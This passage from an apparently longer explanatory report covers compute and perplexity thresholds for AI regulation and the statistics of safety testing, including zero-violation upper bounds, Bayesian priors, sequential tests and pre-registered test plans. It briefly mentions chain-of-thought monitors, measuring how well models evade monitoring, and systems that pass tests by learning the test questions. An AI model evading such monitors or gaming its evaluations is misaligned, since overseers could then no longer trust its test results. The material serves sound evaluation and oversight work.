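Any fixed compute threshold will also go out of date. Nesov guesses that new training methods in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third, so a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would now take 10²⁶. If methods keep improving, a legislature that never revises its threshold will miss more and more dangerous models, while one that keeps lowering it will cover more small developers whose models are harmless. backslashN has a larger worry, that proposed international agreements to slow AI by monitoring big computing clusters would become harder to enforce, because the less compute a dangerous model needs, the more places there are to train one undetected.

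The EU law partly addresses the limits of a compute threshold by allowing exceptions in both directions. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, and a developer whose model exceeds that threshold can argue that it does not pose such a risk. The threshold therefore determines only who bears the initial burden of proof, which is similar to the Frontier Model Forum's idea of a first filter.

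### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Perplexity, the quantity that Pachocki proposed in November 2026 as a basis for shared limits, avoids one weakness of compute. When a developer finds a more efficient way of training, the compute falls but the model's skill at predicting text does not. To calculate perplexity, a developer runs the model on text it has not seen and records the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next:

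log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × sum of ln(probability of each actual token)

Here *n* is the number of tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. A score of 0.7 means that, on a geometric average, the model gave the right token a probability of about one half.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach about 0.68 to 0.7. He admits that he doesn't know what these capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone towards this would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning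 a model writes out before it answers.

A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It proposed that the first check concern how well people can monitor a model. According to the summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the post does not specify the first cutoff or the evidence needed to pass, so the proposal still had no defined limit at the start of December 2026.

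Comparing companies on that scale takes care because their software may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 140. If one company's software divides the passage into 200 tokens and the other's into 250, their scores are 0.70 and 0.56. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that didn't adjust for this would make Anthropic's models look more advanced than they are. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is easy. The arithmetic is, since one can divide by the number of characters instead, but agreeing on the test text is harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that differences in training data also affect the scores, although he supports publishing them.

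A larger problem is that perplexity doesn't reflect post-training, the later reinforcement-learning stage. Mowshowitz notes that, by OpenAI's own figures, perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite almost three years of progress. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On the same index, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the lower loss.

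Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He took 19 reasoning models that anybody can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a line that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved (with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). If that carried over to the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would carry over neatly. One reason to expect a smaller effect is that developers who can't improve pretraining would move money and researchers to post-training, which they had less reason to do during the period he studied.

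Kaplan warns that this shift could bring its own alignment risks through heavier reinforcement learning. Developers might also find ways to make perplexity look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be arbitrarily capable. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, barring deliberate sabotage.

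The link from perplexity to harm is at least as uncertain as the one from compute. Radar Digital reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, estimated that OpenAI's perplexity has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025, yet measures of capability have not sped up to match. Nobody yet knows which dangerous ability will appear at 0.69. Anthropic would instead combine tests of finished models' capabilities with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the development work AI is doing. It would also give independent evaluators access to the laboratories' internal processes. These quantities are more directly related to the feared harms than perplexity is, but developers would still have to agree on how to measure each one and where to set the limits.

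## What zero violations in a test shows

The assistant's company has to use 1,000 clean answers to draw a conclusion about all the answers the public will receive. Statistics supports that conclusion if the test prompts are a fair sample of real use and the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another. Ten answers to the same prompt are not fully independent, which weakens the company's case, but treating them as independent at first makes the calculation easier to follow.

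### Deriving the upper bound

If each answer independently has a probability *p* of containing a violation, the probability of no violations in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assistant with a violation rate of 1% would produce no violations in about one of every 23,000 tests of 1,000 answers each. At a rate of 0.2%, this would happen in 13.5% of tests, and at 0.1%, in 37%.

The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean test has only a 5% chance of happening:

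(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in a 1983 article titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

| Independent clean tests | Exact upper bound (95%) | Rule of three |
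|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% |

The upper bound on the assistant's violation rate is 0.30%, three times its limit of 0.1%, so the result does not establish that the assistant meets the limit, even if the tests are independent. An assistant that broke the rule twice as often as permitted would also show no violations in more than one test in eight. The company would need 2,995 independent answers without a violation to bring the bound below 0.1%.

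At 99% confidence, the bound rises to 0.46%. Some evaluators report a two-sided 95% interval, which reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction, so their upper bound for the same 1,000 answers would be 0.37%. The test supports the 0.1% limit only at 63% confidence, which few regulators would accept.

The same calculation works for any number of violations. If the assistant had committed one violation, its upper bound would have been about 0.47%. *CORE-RL* (2026) evaluates control policies that software has learned by trial and error. To support a failure limit of 5% at 90% confidence, it requires 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one does and 306 if ten do. A tester who sees a failure can still support the limit by running enough further tests, provided the plan allowed for this from the start.

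The first row of the table applies to people who let AI agents act on their own after a trial period. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers a rule under which an operator stops reviewing a type of action once a person has approved it ten times in a row. After ten approvals in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. The approvals may also be poor evidence of how the agent would behave without the reviewer, because the reviewer was rejecting bad actions and each rejection reset the count to zero, so every run of ten contains no rejections by definition.

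### The same problem in medicine

Hanley and Lippman-Hand's best-known example concerns a contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent had such a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. The old agent would also have caused no serious reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time, so the new agent's record gave little reason to switch.

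In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) asked surgeons to apply the same rule whenever a published complication rate is zero, and to their own operations that have not yet gone disastrously wrong.

Drug regulators use the bound. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline agreed with the United States and Japan, covers drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that don't threaten life. Under it, regulators accept 100 patients treated for a year as part of the evidence. If none has a serious adverse event, the guideline states, there is "reasonable assurance" that the yearly incidence is at most 3%. Regulators expect about 1,500 people to take the drug before approval, and the guideline states that trials of this size are not expected to characterise events that affect fewer than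 one patient in 1,000.

The assistant's limit is exactly one in 1,000, the frequency at which drug regulators stop expecting trials to detect a side effect. A software company has much less excuse for stopping there, since testing 3,000 more answers costs very little compared with enrolling 3,000 more patients.

### What 95% confidence leaves open

The 95% describes the method over many tests, not this one assistant, and the difference matters in practice.

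If a laboratory tests 1,000 assistants, each with a true violation rate of 0.4%, and collects 1,000 answers from each, about 18 will pass without a violation. The laboratory will calculate an upper bound of 0.30% for each of those 18, and all 18 bounds will be wrong. The method still meets its stated confidence level, because the other 982 or so assistants will each have at least one violation and receive bounds above 0.4%. But a customer who hears only about the tests without violations will see only the wrong bounds.

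If the laboratory had instead tested 1,000 assistants with a rate of 0.01%, about 905 would have passed and every bound would have been right. How much to trust a bound from a clean test therefore depends partly on which systems people are testing, and the test result doesn't show that.

### From one answer to millions

A violation rate that looks small for one answer may mean many violations across a product. Suppose the assistant grows from a billion answers a year to ten million a day. A rate exactly at the limit would mean 10,000 violations daily. The clean test does not rule out a rate of 0.30%, which would mean about 30,000 a day, though the true number could also be zero.

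A test with no violations gives only limited assurance about later use. If the true rate is at the upper bound from *n* clean tests, the chance of at least one violation in the next *m* uses is 1 − 0.05^(*m*/*n*). A clean test of 1,000 answers is thus compatible with a rate that has a 95% chance of producing at least one violation in the next 1,000. At that rate, one person who asked 100 questions would have a 26% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* makes the same point about agents: at a failure rate of 0.5% per action, 1,000 unattended actions carry five expected failures and a 99.3% chance of at least one.

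The arithmetic is harder when the harm takes several steps. Developers sometimes test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure, by dividing the task into milestones. They start the agent at each milestone and see whether it can reach the next. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) found that what it means if every such attempt fails depends on what an agent loses when it fails in real use.

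Let *p* be the chance of passing a milestone in one attempt, *k* the number of milestones and *B* the number of attempts that the agent can make in total. When *p* is very small, the chance of completing the task is approximately:

- *B* × *pᵏ*, if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning
- (*B* × *p*)ᵏ / *k*!, if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed

An agent that must start over after each failure has to pass every milestone in a row, while one that can save its progress needs to pass each milestone only once, however often it fails. In the researchers' example, the task has four milestones and the agent fails ten times at each. If the agent has to start over each time, those 40 failures show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If it can save its progress, they show this for only ten attempts.

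The result also depends on the assumption that the agent's chance of success in real use is never higher than it was from the prepared starting points, whatever the agent has learned along the way. The test can't check this assumption, which might well be false for an agent that remembers why its last attempt failed.

### Adding what people already believed

Bayesian statistics gives a probability that the assistant's violation rate is below some value. It requires a prior, which describes how likely each possible rate seemed before the test. The test result then updates the prior to a posterior distribution.

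Statisticians often describe a prior for a rate with a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*) after *n* clean tests. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. Statisticians use both when they want the prior to have little influence, but the two give noticeably different answers for the assistant.

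| Prior | 95% upper bound | Probability that the rate is below 0.1% | Chance of a violation in the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.30% | 63% | 0.10% |
| Jeffreys | 0.19% | 84% | 0.05% |
| Uniform, plus 1,000 clean answers from an earlier version | 0.15% | 86% | 0.05% |

The uniform prior gives almost the same bound as the ordinary method, because its bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)) and adding one test to 1,000 makes little difference. The Jeffreys prior cuts the bound by more than a third without any new evidence. If the assistant had committed ten violations, the two priors would have given nearly equal bounds of 1.69% and 1.63%. The prior matters most when the testers have seen no violations, because a clean test doesn't show how far below the bound the rate lies.

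Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that no supposedly neutral prior is neutral when no events have been observed. Both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior put half their probability on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent or a commercial assistant. Other "neutral" priors can make the upper bound arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend choosing a prior that reflects what people actually know. For the new contrast agent, they assumed an average risk equal to the old agent's 0.15%, and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients without an event, their upper bound was 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the 1.8% from the rule of three.

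Their advice is sound for a hospital that has no stake in the answer, but riskier for a company that wants to pass. The third row of the table shows how much a company could gain by counting an earlier version's clean test in full. Doing so may be reasonable if the new version differs only slightly, but if the company has retrained the model, the old answers are evidence about a different system. A regulator could ask the company to publish its prior before the test and to report the result under both that prior and a uniform one.

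Winkler and his co-authors also warn against treating an upper bound as a cautious estimate for every purpose. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was below 2% if the rule-of-three bound was used as the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% with their own best estimate of that rate. Using the upper bound made it too easy to dismiss a real alarm. A company could make the same mistake if its safety monitor had never raised a false alarm in testing and it used an upper bound on the false-alarm rate to judge the monitor's first alarm.

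### When a test covers every case

All this uncertainty comes from sampling, and it disappears if the test covers everything that can happen. Suppose a telephone service offers 1,000 menu choices and always plays the same recording for each. If someone listens to all 1,000 recordings and finds no violation, the violation rate is zero, and no upper bound is needed. The assistant also gave 1,000 answers without a violation, but they are only a sample, because the public can type an unlimited variety of questions and the assistant may answer the same question differently each time.

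For some programs, a proof can replace part of the testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a tool that combines proof with sampling. In one example, a simple safety monitor receives a number as input, and numbers below 50 make up 99.43% of real use. The tool proves that the monitor gives the right result for every number below 50, so the failure rate can't exceed 0.57%, even before any testing. It then samples only from the unproved region, where each test is 176 times as informative as a test drawn from all inputs. The tool works on deterministic programs with a known distribution of inputs, conditions that a chat assistant is far from meeting. But an assistant's developer could use the same approach on a simple part of the system, such as a filter that blocks a fixed list of commands.

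### How far a clean test should move belief

An upper bound separates the rates that a test rejects from those it doesn't, but it doesn't tell a reader how much more confident to become. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers that question with a likelihood ratio. Kaur, who works at the security firm APIsec, compares two hypotheses, a higher violation rate and a lower one, and asks how much more probable a clean test is under one than the other:

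likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

The odds in favour of the higher rate after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the test was no evidence either way, and a ratio near zero means it was strong evidence for the lower rate. Every row of the table starts from even odds. The rows with 520 prompts are Kaur's, and 520 is also the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests.

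| Clean tests | Rates compared | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the higher rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 520 | 1% against 0.5% | 0.073 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% against 0.1% | 0.37 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 1% against 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

In the first row, 520 clean answers lower a person's probability only from 50% to 44%, so they are almost no evidence. In the second, the same 520 answers shift the odds about fourteenfold. The only difference is that violations are ten times as common under both hypotheses, which makes their absence more surprising. For the assistant, the clean test nearly rules out a violation rate of 1% but leaves a 27% chance that the rate is twice the limit.

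A test of 520 answers is too small to provide much evidence about violations as rare as 0.1%. Kaur's first comparison looked weak partly because its two rates, 0.1% and 0.05%, are so close together. But even when a 0.1% rate is compared with a model that never commits a violation, 520 clean answers give a ratio of only 0.59.

With this method, a single violation in 520 answers can be evidence for the lower of two violation rates. When the rates are 1% and 0.5%, it favors 0.5% by a factor of nearly seven, because a model with a 1% rate should have committed about five violations and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single violation favors the higher rate, and it is stronger evidence than a clean test would have been for the lower one. A single violation and a clean test are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the higher rate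 is about 0.13% and the lower rate is half that. A violation is still serious when it favors the lower rate, because one reproducible recipe for a nerve agent proves that the model can supply it, however many clean answers the model also gives. Clean answers alone can never prove that the model is unable to supply one.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator should want a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower. Meeting that standard takes 915 tests without a violation to distinguish a violation rate of 1% from 0.5%, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%.

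Developers can also learn more by using better tests instead of running more of them. An expert team might get a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If that team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 without a violation, when comparing violation rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure lowers the odds much less, and even five independent failures lower them less than one failure in the first case. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real team. Measuring the 90% figure would require trying the same attack on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur finds that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often the attack works on them.

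### Eight public test suites

Kaur then compared the sizes of eight public evaluation suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts, with what people use them to show. If 299 prompts produce no violations, they support an upper limit of 1% on the violation rate at 95% confidence, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. A limit of 5% takes only 59 such prompts, and a limit of 10% takes 29. Even a small test can therefore reveal a badly broken safeguard quickly, which is a reason not to dismiss all benchmarks as worthless.

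Every suite is too small to support the assistant's limit of 0.1%. A model with exactly that violation rate would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time, and all 2,100 prompts of the largest suite 12% of the time. The suites are also weak at showing that one model is safer than another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a violation rate of 1%, testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the eight suites, the chance is between 15% and 59%. Showing an improvement is harder than supporting a limit for a single model, so a suite that is large enough to support a limit may be too small to show an improvement.

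The audit considers only the size of the suites. Kaur assumed the violation rates and did not measure them on any model. Two of the eight suites don't count harmful answers. XSTest, the smallest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench, the largest, consists of multiple-choice questions. Zero wrong choices on SafetyBench's 2,100 questions would give an upper bound of 0.14% on the rate of wrong choices, not on the rate of dangerous answers. The conclusion that the suites are too small for a limit of 0.1% still holds, because the suites that do elicit harmful answers are no larger than SafetyBench.

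Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, found the same weakness in published claims about what models cannot do. They treat "the model lacks this capability" as a claim that the model's success rate is below a stated limit. By that standard, several widely cited evaluations ran too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

Readers can rarely do this check themselves. In nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful answers and tests. A developer that found no harmful answers among 520 in a rare category of harm could, without new data, publish an upper bound of one in 174 on the rate of harmful answers instead of announcing that it observed none.

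## Designing a test that can pass or fail a system

Developers can work out how large a test must be before they run it. If they will accept only a clean result, and want a system exactly at the limit to pass no more than 5% of the time, solving the equation for the zero-violation bound gives the number of independent tests:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*₀) ≈ 3 / *p*₀

The assistant's limit of 0.1% requires the 2,995 answers calculated earlier, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million. A person judging one answer a minute would need about 50 hours for the smaller test and nearly six years of non-stop work for the larger one, so limits that low usually need other kinds of evidence as well.

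This calculation controls only the probability of passing a system that is over its limit (a false pass), not the probability of failing one that is under its limit (a false fail).

### The cost of demanding zero

Suppose the assistant's true violation rate is 0.05%, half its limit. It ought to pass, but it has only about a 22% chance of giving 2,995 answers without a violation. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a violation rate of one in 58,000, which is 1/58 of the limit.

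Testers can reduce false fails by collecting more answers and allowing some violations. Under each design in the table, a system with a violation rate exactly at the 0.1% limit has a 5% chance of passing.

| Violations allowed | Answers needed | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at twice the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 1 in 400 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 1 in 1,300 |
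| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% | 1 in 30,000 |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% | 1 in 700,000 |
| 20 | about 29,060 | 94% | 1 in 150 million |

The rule that allows ten violations is more likely than the rule that allows none to fail a bad system and to pass a good one, because it uses nearly six times as many answers. Ten violations in 16,960 answers is an observed rate of 0.059%, well under the limit.

A longer test also lets the developer estimate the violation rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) studies rare coding mistakes, such as an equality check whose running time can leak information. Two thousand runs per model typically produced no failures before or after fine-tuning on secure code, so they couldn't show whether the fine-tuning had helped. An assistant whose violation rate is half the limit would commit eight or nine violations in 16,960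 answers, enough for a rough estimate.

False fails also weaken the incentive to improve. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on inspecting batches of goods, argues that inspection motivates suppliers to meet the agreed quality because rejected batches cost them money. Under the zero-violation rule, a developer who cuts the violation rate from 0.1% to 0.05% raises the chance of passing only from 5% to 22%.

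The 0.1% limit already permits a million answers in every billion that could help someone injure a person. If allowing ten such answers in a test seems wrong, the remedy is a lower limit, because requiring zero violations in a small test does not lower the permitted rate.

### Choosing the two risks

A developer can also choose both risks first and calculate the size of the test from them. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, does this for systems that detect obstacles on railway tracks. If *p* is the rate that the developer expects of a good system, the approximate number of tests is:

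*n* ≥ [*z*₁ √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₂ √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*)²

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the normal distribution values for the accepted risks of a false fail and a false pass. For a 20% risk of a false fail, *z*₁ is 0.84, and for a 5% risk of a false pass, *z*₂ is 1.64. With those risks, an assistant expected to be at half its limit needs about 20,000 answers. One expected to be only 10% below its limit needs nearly 600,000, because the test then has to distinguish 0.09% from 0.1%. A developer can therefore shorten the test by building a system that is well under the limit.

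Factory inspectors compare test designs using an "operating characteristic" curve, which plots the chance of acceptance against the true defect rate. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the example of a plan that inspects 52 items and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. This plan accepts a batch with 5% defects about 74% of the time and one with 10% defects about 22% of the time. A regulator who knew only that three defects were allowed would not know either of these acceptance rates.

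The curve also shows whom a plan favours. Two tests can both use the figures 0.1% and 95% and protect the public very differently. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *7 CFR Part 43*, defines an "acceptable quality level" as the defect rate at which its plans accept a batch about 95% of the time. By contrast, when a safety limit is tested at 95% confidence, a system exactly at the limit fails 95% of the time. To treat 0.1% as an acceptable quality level, the 16,960-answer test would have to allow about 24 violations, and it would then have a 44% chance of passing a system 50% over the limit.

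### Stopping at a good moment

All these calculations assume that testers fix the number of answers in advance, but testers often check the results as they come in. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes researchers who look after 100, 500 or 1,000 trials and then decide whether to continue, and warns that ordinary confidence intervals are not guaranteed to hold when researchers work this way.

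Suppose the company plans a clean test of 2,995 answers but sees a violation at answer 2,000. It then switches to the second design in the table, continues to 4,740 answers and passes the system if there are no more violations. Each design alone has a 5% chance of a false pass, but a company that is ready to switch gives a system at the limit two chances to pass, which raises the risk of a false pass to 7.6%. For this reason, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say of their own clean-test method that if testers choose the counts or the pass rule after seeing responses, the combined rule needs its own calibration.

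The risk of wrongly passing a system grows with each extra chance to pass. If the company recalculates its 95% upper bound after each answer, stops as soon as the bound falls below 0.1%, and gives up only at the eleventh violation, a system exactly at the limit passes about 16% of the time. If the company never gave up, the system would be certain to pass eventually.

### Tests designed to stop early

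The statistician Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). The testers choose two violation rates, here the limit of 0.1% and a good rate of 0.05%. After each answer, they update the likelihood ratio of the good rate to the limit. The ratio starts at 1, rises by about 0.05% with each clean answer (a factor of 0.9995/0.999) and halves with each violation.

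In a slightly cautious version, the system passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it falls to 0.2. An assistant with no violations passes after 5,987 answers, and each violation raises the number of answers needed by 1,386. An assistant fails if it commits three violations in the first 940 answers. The chance of a false pass stays below 5% even though the testers check the ratio after every answer.

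An assistant at half its limit would pass about 85% of the time and need about 14,700 answers on average. A fixed-length test with nearly the same risks needs about 20,700. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who studied tests for dangerous capabilities, report an average saving of up to 40% when the capability is absent. But the length of any one sequential probability ratio test is unpredictable, so testers should set a maximum and not count an undecided result as a pass.

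Newer "anytime-valid" methods keep their guarantee whatever the tester's reason for stopping. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a paper on models that read price charts, gives "the budget ran out" and "the run looked done" as examples of such reasons. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) explains these methods as betting. A tester starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim under test, at odds that give no expected profit if the claim is true. If the claim is true, the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, so reaching 20 units is good evidence against the claim.

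The SPRT's ratio is one such bet against the claim that the assistant is at or over its limit. A tester could instead bet everything on a violation rate of zero. That bet reaches 20 times its starting value after 2,995 clean answers, but one violation reduces it to zero, so the ordinary clean test is an extreme case of the same method. A bet on a rate of 0.05% grows more slowly but keeps some of its value after a violation.

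Some anytime-valid methods are poorly suited to rare violations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives a simple method that would need about 19 million clean answers to support the assistant's limit. The paper uses it to evaluate explanations of how models work internally, where scores need not be so close to zero.

Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor choose each new case in light of earlier results. This method can test the claim that no sizeable group of cases falls below a target, but it can't estimate average performance, because the auditor deliberately picks hard cases. In simulations with a planted weakness, an auditor who knew where to look could expose it with 15 to 25 cases, while auditors who followed fixed sampling plans often passed the same system, so a pass depends on the auditor's skill. They also prove that an auditor can't usefully declare a pass before using up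 a search budget chosen in advance.

Some Bayesians consider all this unnecessary. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) relies on the principle that a posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping doesn't matter. The paper notes that this may not hold if test items are chosen adaptively or the model changes during the test. The principle is sound for someone who trusts the prior, but it doesn't limit how often bad systems pass. With a uniform prior, a company that stopped at the first favourable moment would pass a system at the limit about 16% of the time. A regulator dealing with many companies that each choose when to stop has good reason to want the stronger guarantee.

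### Several kinds of harm at once

Suppose the company extends its test to twelve kinds of harm, each with a limit of 0.1% and its own test, which the assistant passes only if none of 2,995 answers is harmful. If the assistant is exactly at the limit in all twelve, it has a 46% chance of passing at least one. If the company advertised whichever categories passed, it would often be advertising a false pass.

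The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of *m* categories at an error risk of 0.05/*m* instead of 0.05. This keeps the chance of one or more false passes to at most 5%. With twelve categories, the number of clean answers needed in each rises from 2,995 to 5,478. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive this correction and the Simes correction for testing several capabilities together.

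Other procedures pass more items at the same overall risk. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) uses Hochberg's procedure, which is valid if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) defends the simpler Bonferroni correction because it doesn't depend on such conditions, and suggests shortening the list of things to test before abandoning the correction.

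A company that claims only that the assistant passed *every* category doesn't need the correction, because an assistant over the limit in any category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test. The main problem is instead false fails. An assistant whose violation rate is half the limit in every category would get through all twelve tests without a violation about once in 64 million attempts. If each test allowed 30 violations in about 40,700 answers, the same assistant would pass all twelve about 80% of the time, but the company would have to collect nearly half a million answers.

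Testers can also correct for the opposite error, false fails. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating healthcare AI, does this across eight criteria. It also gives an "inconclusive" verdict when the confidence interval includes the threshold, which is more honest than forcing a pass or a fail from too little data.

Pooling the categories reduces the number of cases a test needs but can hide poor performance in one category, as AILuminate's overall rate can. Zhou and colleagues examined a system that extracts 28 kinds of social information, such as housing stability, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above their 83% target, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. Wiesbrock gives an invented example in which a train's detector may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one in ten billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million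 dark-skinned people, so if the groups are equal in size, the average is almost exactly at the limit. If the limit is meant to protect each group, testers have to apply it to each group separately and collect enough cases from each.

### Repairing a system and testing it again

A developer who finds violations will want to fix them and rerun the same questions to check the repair. This is good engineering, but a clean result no longer supports an upper bound on the violation rate. The bound requires the questions to be a fair sample of use for the system under test, and the developer has now changed that system in response to them.

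In an extreme case, an assistant with a violation rate of 0.5% commits 15 violations on 3,000 questions, and the developer adds a filter that blocks only those 15 questions. When the same 3,000 questions are run again, the assistant commits no violations, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0.1%. The violation rate on new questions is still 0.5%. If the second run had used 3,000 new questions, the chance of finding no violations would have been less than one in three million.

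Most repairs are more general than that, but the old questions can't measure how much more. Kaur accepts a safety claim only if passing reflects real safety and not "having learned to pass". The old questions are still useful for checking that a known fault hasn't returned.

Fresh questions restore the bound for one test, but each repeated attempt gives the assistant another chance to pass by luck. If the assistant is still exactly at its limit after each repair, and each test gives it a 5% chance of passing, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. To keep the total risk within 5%, the developer can divide it among the attempts in advance, for example by allowing 2.5% for the first and 1.25% for the second, then halving the allowance each time. A test that permits no failures would then need 3,688 answers on the first attempt, 4,380 on the second and 5,073 on the third.

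*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of error budget to programs that repeatedly edit themselves. In each round, the edited versions are compared with the current one on a fixed set of tasks. The round ends with an edited version accepted, a finding that none is better, or no decision. In six recorded runs, the method produced no wrong verdicts and needed an average of 19.4% of the possible scores. The tasks can be reused because the guarantee covers only which version scores better on them. The researchers used new tasks to test whether the edits helped elsewhere.

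### What to fix in writing

Kaur points out that medicine came to require pre-registered trials after disasters such as thalidomide, and that an AI laboratory can likewise calculate, before running a test, what a result would let it claim. In Levy and Perl's scheme, a retest against the same published limit and range of inputs confirms or overturns the original certificate.

A plan for the assistant might read as follows.

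| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| System | One exact version, including its standing instructions and filters, unchanged during the test |
| Questions | A random sample from the intended use, with one answer to each |
| Violations | The written rule, the judge, and how to count unreadable or disputed answers |
| Limit | 0.1% of answers, for one kind of harm |
| Length | About 18,390 answers |
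| Pass rule | Ten violations or fewer |
| Early stopping | Fail at the eleventh violation, with no early pass |
| Retests | One, after repairs, with the same rule and new questions |
| Risk of a false pass | At most 5% over both attempts |

The test is longer than the 16,960 answers in the earlier design because each attempt is allowed only half of the 5% risk. An assistant whose violation rate is half the limit would pass the first attempt about 68% of the time. The test can stop at the eleventh violation because the assistant can no longer pass. The company should give the plan to an outsider before the first answer and report every test it starts. Otherwise, it could abandon a test that was going badly and present the next one as its first.

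## Why the true violation rate can exceed the calculated bound

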